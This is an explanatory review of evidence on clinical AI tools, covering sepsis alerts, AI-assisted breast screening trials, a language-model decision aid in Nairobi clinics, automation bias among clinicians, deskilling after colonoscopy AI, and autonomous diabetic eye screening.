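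Clinicians had already recognised sepsis in many of those patients. An alert could most help patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, but only 183 of the patients the model flagged were in this group, or about one in 38.

A more favourable result came from TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams and colleagues, 2022) covered five hospitals and 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the other patients.

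Wong and colleagues tested whether Epic's model could identify sepsis, not whether its alerts changed anyone's treatment. Adams and colleagues studied deaths, but every patient in their main comparison had triggered a TREWS alert, and they compared those whose clinicians responded quickly with those whose clinicians didn't. A ward with enough nurses may both confirm alerts faster and give better care, so its patients could do better even if the alert were useless. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but they couldn't adjust for everything that makes a clinician respond late. Suchi Saria, who led the development of TREWS, also founded a company that sells it.

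Epic has since revised its model and advises hospitals to train it on their own patients, so the 2021 figures do not describe its current product. A large randomised trial, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024), tested a much simpler alert that applied a fixed rule to breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. The researchers switched on the alert in 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals in random order. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert (confidence interval 7% to 23%).

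This trial is better evidence of reduced harm than either earlier study, because the wards got the alert in random order. However, wards had the alert mostly in the later months of the trial, which ran through the first part of the COVID-19 pandemic. The result therefore depends on how well the analysis allowed for changes in patients and care over that time. It also does not show whether a machine-learning model would do better than the simple rule.

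### Breast screening in Sweden

In many European countries, two radiologists read every screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, so that the second can catch the first's mistakes. Radiologists are in short supply, so the MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether software could do part of the second reader's job.

The software first gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. The software also marks suspicious areas on the image for the radiologists, according to Lund University, which helped run the trial.

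If a tenth of examinations score 10, 1,000 women need 1,100 readings, compared with 2,000 under standard double reading. That would be a 45% reduction, and the reduction in MASAI was 44%.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result, which concerns interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. The trial assigned 53,043 women to screening with the software and 52,872 to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

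| Outcome | With the software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

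The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with the software, but the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, which is consistent with anything from a 35% lower rate to an 18% higher one. The trial was designed to test whether the software was no more than 20% worse, and the software narrowly passed. Gommers and colleagues, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), acknowledged that the trial was too small to show that the software was better.

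The software helped radiologists find more cancers, but it is less clear whether it prevented harm. Over the whole trial, it led to about 75 more cancers found at screening and only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have come to light before the next screening round. Some would have been found at that round, perhaps when they were larger. Others might never have caused symptoms, and for women with those cancers, an earlier diagnosis only brings unnecessary treatment.

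This also affects the rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%. Every extra cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, whether or not it would have caused harm. If the software had found the same extra cancers but prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

The expert panel argues that finding the extra cancers was a real benefit, since most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is reasonable, because invasive cancers are more likely to become dangerous than those confined to the milk ducts. The next screening round would be a better comparison, because radiologists should then find fewer cancers in that group of women if the software found dangerous cancers early.

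Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure of radiologists' errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), Swiss radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 women who later had an interval cancer, and could see signs of cancer in only 31% of cases. If the same share applies to MASAI, about 29 of the roughly 93 interval cancers under double reading were visible at screening. A reduction of 11 would then be a large part of what better reading could achieve, unless the software can detect signs that people can't see.

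Newer breast-screening software may mainly improve scores for cancers that radiologists already find. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in the MASAI trial with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share hardly changed (44.5% and 45.0%).

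There was little sign that the extra detection came with more false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the trial's interim results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists called back 2.2% of women for more tests with the software and 2.0% without it, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

### Germany's PRAIM study

PRAIM, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), tested different software in the German screening programme and followed 463,094 women at 12 sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% after adjustment (95% CI 5.7% to 30.8%). They did not call back a larger share of women when they used the software.

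The German software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal, which let radiologists get through them faster. If a radiologist was about to clear one of the most suspicious images, an alert appeared and marked the area of concern. This happened in about 1.5% of examinations, and radiologists changed their minds in roughly a quarter of those cases. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

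That count is unusually direct evidence of a machine catching human errors, because each radiologist had made a decision before the alert appeared. But a second radiologist also read every examination and might have caught some of the 204 anyway.

PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because it was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, so they may have used it more on some kinds of image than on others. The researchers adjusted for who read the images and for the software's assessment of them, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. The 2025 paper also has no interval cancer results, so its evidence covers detection but not yet harm.

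Detection improved in both the German and Swedish programmes. The German programme kept both readers and saved some time on normal images, while the Swedish programme removed most second readings. A health service short of radiologists will probably prefer the Swedish approach, but that approach relies more on the software because most women have only one human reader.

### A language model in Nairobi's clinics

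Older decision support needed a rule or a dedicated model for each problem. A language model, software trained on huge amounts of text, can comment on almost any clinical note. Language models can greatly improve physicians' accuracy on written test cases. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. But test questions contain all the relevant facts and carry no risk to patients.

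The largest study with real patients took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the record in the background as the officer types. It shows a green tick if it finds no problems and a yellow bell for moderate ones. For serious problems, it shows a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

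In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned clinicians within each clinic to work with the AI tool (57 clinicians) or without it (49). The study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The table shows the main period, from March. The error rates are calculated from the reported reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

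| Type of error | Visits with an error, without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Ordering tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Even with the tool, about half of the visits had a treatment error by the raters' standard. Raters found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where the tool's last verdict on treatment was green and in 68% of those where it was red.

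The alerts had little effect until Penda persuaded clinicians to use them. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be due to chance, and clinicians with the tool left serious concerns unresolved nearly as often as those without it. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. By the end, the share of visits with an unresolved red alert had fallen to 20% with the tool, compared with 40% without it. Clinicians also seemed to learn to avoid some errors before the tool could flag them, as the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check dropped from 45% to 35%.

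The Penda study's error rates call for caution, partly because two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Random disagreement tends to make a real difference look smaller, so the true reduction could be larger. But the raters saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. A clinician who asks about a cough but records it only after a prompt will get a better rating without having given better care. In Nigeria, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had on-site physicians, who could check a plan against the actual patient, assess plans made with and without a language model's feedback. OpenAI also funded the Penda study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis.

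The results for patients were much less clear. When Penda phoned eight days later, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

Patients' reports are also a poor guide to errors. Patients who received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate drugs (12.3%). Presumably, some patients who want an antibiotic they don't need are satisfied when they receive it.

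Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. An infant with low oxygen died after the tool had recommended oxygen in several red alerts. At the time, the alerts did not reliably appear on screen, and it is unclear whether anyone saw them.

Penda's earlier version of the tool had a more worrying record. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 and found harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). In 67 cases, the recommendation ended up in the final notes. The tool also led clinicians to remove a risk completely in 118 cases, so it probably did more good than harm, but by a much smaller margin than the benefits alone suggest. Penda's own reviewers had found no unsafe advice when they audited 100 cases from that version. At a rate of 7.8%,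 they would almost certainly have found some, so they must have applied a more lenient standard or seen very different cases.

### The trial that counted treatment failures

Four days after the first study ended, a trial began at Penda to find out whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI, which had given Penda computing credits, had no role in the design or analysis. Three Penda staff members co-wrote both studies, but independent physicians judged the trial's main outcome without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

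The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included patients who came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or died. It also included some errors, such as a missed diagnosis, so it isn't a pure measure of harm.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

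The group with more failures did better after adjustment because the clinics contributed very unequal numbers to the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients with the tool and 9% of those without it, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If failures are more common at some clinics than others, the raw totals are misleading and the adjustment is right. But any apparent benefit then appears only after the adjustment, which is another reason not to rely on it.

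The tool did improve the care that clinicians recorded. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But clinicians with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly to feverish patients or at diagnosing high blood pressure, although some of these comparisons had small samples.

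The tool again appears to have reduced errors without clearly changing patient outcomes. At least three factors could have limited or hidden any benefit to patients. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the red alerts that the physicians reviewed, though the physicians considered 92% of those alerts safe and appropriate. Some officers in the comparison group had presumably used the tool in the earlier study and learned from it. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it was far too small to detect a modest benefit.

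A hypothetical example shows how unrealistic a halving of treatment failures was. Suppose diagnostic errors cause a fifth of treatment failures, and the tool prevents 16% of those errors. The failure rate would then fall from 2.0% to 1.94%, a relative reduction of about 3%. A trial would need roughly 1.5 million patients to have a good chance of detecting that difference. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, so even a large fall in errors barely changes the average outcome.

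A decision support tool may change a great deal for one patient. A Penda clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her spot a child's condition she would otherwise have missed, and that the child might need surgery. A trial of 9,691 people can easily include a few such cases, or a few patients harmed by bad advice, without any effect on its main result. In the trial, 14 patients treated with the tool and 17 treated without it died or went into hospital, and reviewers did not attribute any of these cases to the tool.

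The tool used about 4 cents' worth of computing per patient, while spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower. These figures exclude the cost of building and maintaining the system.

Korom and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI had released more capable models since their study, which used GPT-4o. A newer model might give better advice, but its benefit would still be limited because clinicians would have to act on the advice and most patients would recover without it.

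### Do these systems help tired clinicians?

These studies show that software can catch errors, but they provide little evidence about whether it catches the ones that fatigue causes. Bates and colleagues did not separate the errors of doctors at the end of a long shift from those of doctors who had just arrived. An electronic prescribing system that rejects a tenfold overdose will do so whether the doctor is tired or rested, but we don't know how many of the errors it prevented came from tired doctors.

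The Penda trial found no evidence that the tool's effect differed between day and night, but only 356 of the patients came at night. A failure rate of about 2% would mean seven or eight treatment failures among them across both groups, too few to detect even a large difference. Night is also a rough proxy for fatigue, since a clinician may have slept all day before a night shift.

The best evidence on long spells of reading in breast screening comes from a trial that involved no AI. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection*, studied nearly 1.2 million women in England. Two radiologists read each batch of mammograms, normally in the same order, so if their attention fades, both are most likely to miss cancers near the end. For some batches, the researchers had the second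 reader work in reverse order so that the two would be least alert for different women. Reversing the order did not significantly change how many cancers they found.

This suggests that loss of attention within a batch causes few missed cancers, at least when radiologists can choose when to take a break. If so, the extra cancers detected in MASAI were probably found because the software can recognise suspicious images, not because it never tires. The lighter workload in MASAI might also leave radiologists more rested, but only if hospitals don't give them more work of other kinds. Extra work seems to have cancelled out the benefit of shorter shifts in the ROSTERS trial.

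Penda may already have the data for a more direct test. During the first study, AI Consult also ran for clinicians who couldn't see its alerts, and recorded when it would have warned them. If those hidden alerts became more frequent towards the end of each clinician's shift, that would suggest tiredness was causing errors. The same comparison for clinicians who could see the alerts would show whether the tool was correcting those errors.

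## How clinicians behave when they check AI output

When software drafts the reading of a scan or proposes a diagnosis, its errors reach the patient unless the clinician catches them. AHRQ, an American federal agency that studies healthcare quality, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently.

Automation bias is one reason clinicians fail to catch AI mistakes. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides it into commission errors (following wrong advice) and omission errors (missing what the software did not flag). A radiologist makes a commission error by calling back a healthy woman because the software rated her mammogram as suspicious, and an omission error by clearing a woman whose cancer the software did not mark.

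### Wrong ratings and missing marks

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how 27 radiologists responded to wrong ratings. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with the help of ratings that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

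| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly when the "AI" was right | When the "AI" was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggested rating was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a rating that was too high, which in a real clinic would lead to unnecessary tests.

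These gaps may overstate the harm from wrong ratings, because nobody read the mammograms without a rating and part of each gap may come from correct ratings helping. If very experienced radiologists would get 65% right on their own, for example, wrong ratings would lower their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and correct ones would raise it by about 17. The system was also wrong far more often than any product a hospital would buy. That doesn't necessarily make the results too pessimistic, since people tend to check a machine less when it rarely fails.

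Omission errors are harder to notice because there is no wrong answer on the screen to question. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied these errors in ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial program that marks suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the program missed. The median reader detected 71% of these cancers without the program and 39% with it.

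The readers also did better with the program on 14 mammograms of healthy women that it had wrongly marked, clearing 39% of them compared with 21% before they used it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the program marked three areas, with suspicion scores of 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers had seen something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it, possibly because the low scores reassured them.

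Both results could also be explained by the readers being less inclined to call women back in the second round, which would make them miss more cancers and clear more healthy women whatever the program did. Eye-tracking gives some evidence against this. Taib, quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, says the readers' eye movements changed only when the program was wrong. But the changes were small. On the cancers the program missed, for example, the readers' gaze settled 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without AI.

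Screening can improve overall despite an omission effect this large. Suppose software misses 150 of 1,000 cancers, and using it cuts readers' detection of those 150 from 71% to 39%. Readers would miss 48 more of them, but would still find more cancers in total if the software raised their detection of the other 850 by at least six percentage points. An eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* found this kind of trade-off. Radiologists using AI spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved. MASAI's higher detection rate therefore doesn't show that its radiologists were good at catching the software's misses.

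### Forty-four trained doctors

The randomised trial *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically would still show automation bias by following a language model's errors. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included this training.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the doctors could see the recommendations as the model wrote them. For the other half, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against each one, and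 for sensible next steps.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The raw difference is 11.6 percentage points, but the reported effect is 14.0 (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) because it comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other differences between the groups. With only 22 doctors in each group, chance can easily put slightly stronger doctors in one of them. The wider adjusted gap implies that the doctors who received the errors would otherwise have scored a little higher than the rest.

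The harm from a single planted error may have been greater, at about 28 points per flawed case, if the average covers all six cases and the errors made no difference in the three accurate ones. The errors changed doctors' conclusions as well as their reasoning. Their first-choice diagnosis scored 76.1% with planted errors and 90.5% without.

The 20 hours of training did not fully protect the doctors in this trial from the AI's errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. The AI output also contained errors in half of the cases, far more than a usable product would make.

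A trial in ordinary practice gave less cause for concern. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes from doctors whose consultations a chatbot had assisted with notes from doctors who worked without it. It reports that a classification program could barely tell the two sets apart. This is evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but the comparison would not reveal a doctor who followed bad advice in a few cases.

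### Would a colleague's bad advice do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any inaccurate information would lower doctors' scores in an experiment like the one in Pakistan. If a misleading note from a colleague lowered scores as much, the result would show only that advice influences doctors, whatever its source.

To test whether doctors are less critical of a machine than of a person, a trial would need another group of doctors who receive the same wrong advice but believe it comes from a person. If they do better, doctors are less critical of a machine. If they do just as badly, the problem is advice in general. A group given no advice would show how much wrong advice harms doctors' performance and how much correct advice improves it.

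In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) compared how doctors responded to chest X-ray advice labelled as human or as AI. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine eight X-rays each, with written advice that was accurate for six and inaccurate for two. Human experts had written all the advice, but about half of the participants were told that it came from an AI system and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist.

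Radiologists and the other doctors were both much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and labelling the advice as coming from a machine made no significant difference to their accuracy. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors misdiagnosed both of the X-rays that came with wrong advice. Radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought a machine had produced it, but they were no less likely to be misled by it. Asking clinicians whether they trust a program is therefore a poor way to find out how much they rely on it.

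This supports the objection but does not settle the question for language models, whose long, fluent answers may be more persuasive than a short comment on an X-ray. The label can also matter when all the advice is correct. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, which used the same materials, doctors were more accurate when they believed the advice came from AI.

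When a doctor accepts wrong advice from software, the effect on the patient is the same whether or not the doctor would have believed a colleague too. But this tendency to defer can do more harm with software, because software can show its output on every case before the doctor has formed an opinion, while doctors ask colleagues about only a few cases, usually after looking at them. The remedy also depends on whether the doctor trusts software too much or is too easily swayed by any confident opinion, since lessons on how language models fail will do little for the second problem.

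### A traffic light for doubtful answers

Clinicians could check more selectively if they knew which answers were likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this on 72 doctors trained in AI in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. The doctors could read recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six written cases, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors.

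Half of the doctors also saw two cues. One was the model's accuracy on a benchmark test, to give them realistic expectations. The other was a score and a coloured traffic light for each case, which showed how accurate that recommendation was likely to be. The score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

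The true benefit could therefore be very small or quite large. The trial also cannot show which cue worked, because every doctor in the treatment group saw both. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, since a general accuracy figure is the same whether a given answer is right or wrong.

The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look better than it would be in a clinic. The researchers added these errors to ChatGPT's text, so there was no particular reason to expect the same ones from the other three models. When a language model makes an error of its own, perhaps because a disease is rare or the textbooks are out of date, other models may well make the same error and give the answer a green light.

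Planting errors in half of the cases also makes warnings unusually reliable. A traffic light that turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones would be correct in 89% of its red warnings if half of the recommendations were wrong, but in only 30% if one in 20 were wrong. Doctors could learn to ignore warnings that are mostly false, as they do with drug alerts.

Other ways of showing uncertainty have a mixed record. After the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each output and teaching them how the system reaches its answers, according to RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the study. Gaube and colleagues noticed that doctors felt less confident when they followed inaccurate advice, so showing the software's uncertainty might have persuaded some of them to look again. But confidence displays made no significant difference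 on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues first pooled. Explanations are no more dependable. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* cites a study of a psychiatric prescribing tool in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations.

### Fewer adenomas without the software

All of these remedies depend on clinicians being able to do the task well when they pay attention. If regular use of AI erodes their ability to work without it, they will also become worse at checking its output.

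The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Software can highlight possible adenomas on the video as the doctor works. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without this software at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced it. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%).

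The share of patients in whom clinicians found adenomas fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

However, the study was observational. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the season or some change at the centres may have affected the results. Three months on each side is too short to separate these possibilities from a longer trend.

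Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had got used to having help. Researchers could investigate this by taking the software away for several months, since attention might recover within days while a lost skill would probably take longer to return.

The finding also lacks a replication. The review covered four databases up to August 2026 and identified no other direct study of how clinicians perform without AI after using it. One person selected the studies by judgement and screened them alone, so the review may have missed one. Still, a single before-and-after study is weak support for the claim that AI is deskilling doctors in general.

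The software could still be worth using despite a loss of this size. In two randomised trials that the review describes, similar software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 20.3% to 29.1% and from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a clinic's detection rate rose by 8.8 points with the software, as in the first trial, and fell by six points without it, the clinic would find adenomas in more patients overall if it used the software in more than about 40% of colonoscopies. However, the gain in the second trial was concentrated in small adenomas, and neither trial measured whether fewer people developed cancer. The loss would matter most when the software breaks down or when a doctor moves to a hospital that doesn't have it.

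### Forming a view before seeing the answer

A simple protection against omission errors is to make the clinician commit to an answer before the software shows its own. A radiologist who has to search the whole breast first can't skip an area because the software left it unmarked. Committing first may also reduce commission errors, because people in research cited by Gaube and colleagues gave less weight to advice than to their own judgement.

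Gaube and colleagues suggest showing AI advice only when the doctor asks for it. The doctors in Pakistan could choose whether to consult the AI, but the planted errors still lowered their scores, so showing advice only on request is probably not enough. The doctor needs to record a diagnosis before opening the advice.

The alerts in Germany's PRAIM study partly followed this approach, since they appeared after the radiologist's initial search and so couldn't distort it. But the software also tagged some examinations as "normal", which could encourage radiologists to look at them less carefully.

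A drawback of making doctors decide first is that their reading takes as long as it did before. It may also make them stick to their own answer when the software has a better one. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors who assessed Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. They made more correct choices with AI guidance, but they disregarded correct guidance in nearly 16% of all cases. When they changed their answer, 9% of the changes were from right to wrong even though the software was right.

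*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that doctors using GPT-4 scored much lower than GPT-4 did alone. In the randomised trial of 50 doctors, the median score on written cases was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not test why they benefited so little.

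A remedy for over-reliance on AI can worsen under-reliance, and vice versa. A warning to be sceptical may help doctors reject the planted errors in the Pakistani trial, but it may also make them reject GPT-4's better diagnoses. Doctors need to be able to tell right answers from wrong ones, and general advice to trust AI more, or to trust it less, doesn't teach that.

Dratsch also suggests making doctors feel responsible for the decision, which has the same difficulty. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that a doctor could be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. It endorses a proposal that doctors record why they accepted or rejected the software's advice, with a reason beyond the fact that the software gave it. A hospital could then check how the disagreements turned out and learn whether doctors or the software tend to be right in different kinds of cases,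 although busy doctors may just write a standard phrase.

### Giving each case to a person or a machine

Rajpurkar and Topol propose dividing whole cases between doctors and software, which would avoid much of this problem. Clinicians couldn't follow the software's errors on their own cases, because they wouldn't see its answers, or override its correct results on cases they never saw.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023) helps explain why dividing cases between clinicians and software might work better than having software assist clinicians. In its experiments, professional radiologists diagnosed cases with or without the software's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not do so consistently. Radiologists gave the software too little weight relative to their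 own judgement. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although both opinions were partly based on the same image and so were likely to share errors. The paper concludes that, unless radiologists can correct these habits, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the software alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by the software.

A perspective essay in *JAMA*, described by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it also tends to do better than the two together, so adding a doctor may make care worse. This matches the pattern in the general experiments on people and AI, but it applies only where the software is better than doctors on the patients it will be used on.

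Suppose a clinic has 1,000 cases, 600 routine and 400 difficult. The software gets 1% of the routine cases and 12% of the difficult ones wrong, while a doctor gets 4% and 6% wrong. When a doctor checks the software's answers, they wrongly override 1% of the correct ones.

| Arrangement | Errors in routine cases | Errors in difficult cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 24 | 24 | 48 |
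| Software alone | 6 | 48 | 54 |
| Software takes routine cases, doctor takes difficult ones | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Doctor checks everything and catches half of the software's errors | about 9 | about 28 | about 37 |
| Doctor checks everything and catches 80% | about 7 | about 13 | about 20 |

With these invented numbers, dividing the cases is better than having a doctor who catches half of the software's errors, but worse than having one who catches 80%. Whether division is better therefore depends on how well clinicians check in practice, and the experiments with planted errors give reason to doubt that they catch 80%.

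Dividing cases between software and doctors also requires a reliable way to sort them. If the software misclassifies a difficult case as routine with high confidence, no doctor will look at it. Its error rate can also change after a hospital installs an update or buys a new scanner. Paola Clauser, a radiologist whose editorial Hall quotes, recommends that each institution regularly test its software on a separate set of images that represent its own patients. She proposed this to protect against automation bias, but it would be even more important where no person checks each result.

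Bainbridge's warning about operators who keep only the hard parts of a job applies here too. The 6% error rate in the table is based on the assumption that doctors stay as good at difficult cases when those are the only cases they see.

When breast screening uses double reading, a person and software can assess the same mammogram separately, so neither influences the other. Other readers then arbitrate disagreements where needed. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) tested this on past examinations of 50,000 women from two NHS centres, with 22 readers judging the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. Sensitivity and specificity were no worse, within a margin of 5%, when software replaced the second human reader.

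The study was retrospective, so the readers' decisions did not affect any patient's care. Arbitration also takes up some of the time the software saves. Arbitrators may still defer to the software if they can see its answer, but the arrangement limits that risk to disputed cases and protects the first reader's judgement from the software's mistakes.

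## Medical systems that act without a clinician's review

Software can handle whole cases without a doctor only if it is safe to act on its results unchecked, and few medical systems are trusted to do this. Those systems each do one narrow task, accept only a defined group of patients and have a rule for passing other cases to a clinician. The clearest examples screen the eyes of people with diabetes, adjust insulin doses and report normal chest X-rays. Utah is testing a system that renews prescriptions, but in August 2026 a doctor still had to approve each one.

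### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can cause diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. Treatment can usually save a patient's sight if the damage is found early enough. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review, attributes gaps in screening to a shortage of eye specialists, doctors who don't refer patients and patients who don't attend.

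In April 2018, the FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any specialty. The system, now called LumineticsCore, works in an ordinary doctor's office. A staff member with brief training photographs the patient's eyes. One part of the software checks whether the pictures are clear enough, and another looks for retinopathy that is more than mild and macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Patients with either should see an eye specialist, and the rest should repeat the test in 12 months, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*.

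A needless referral takes some of the patient's time and causes some worry, but the specialist will correct the error. If the software misses the disease, the patient may not be tested again for a year.

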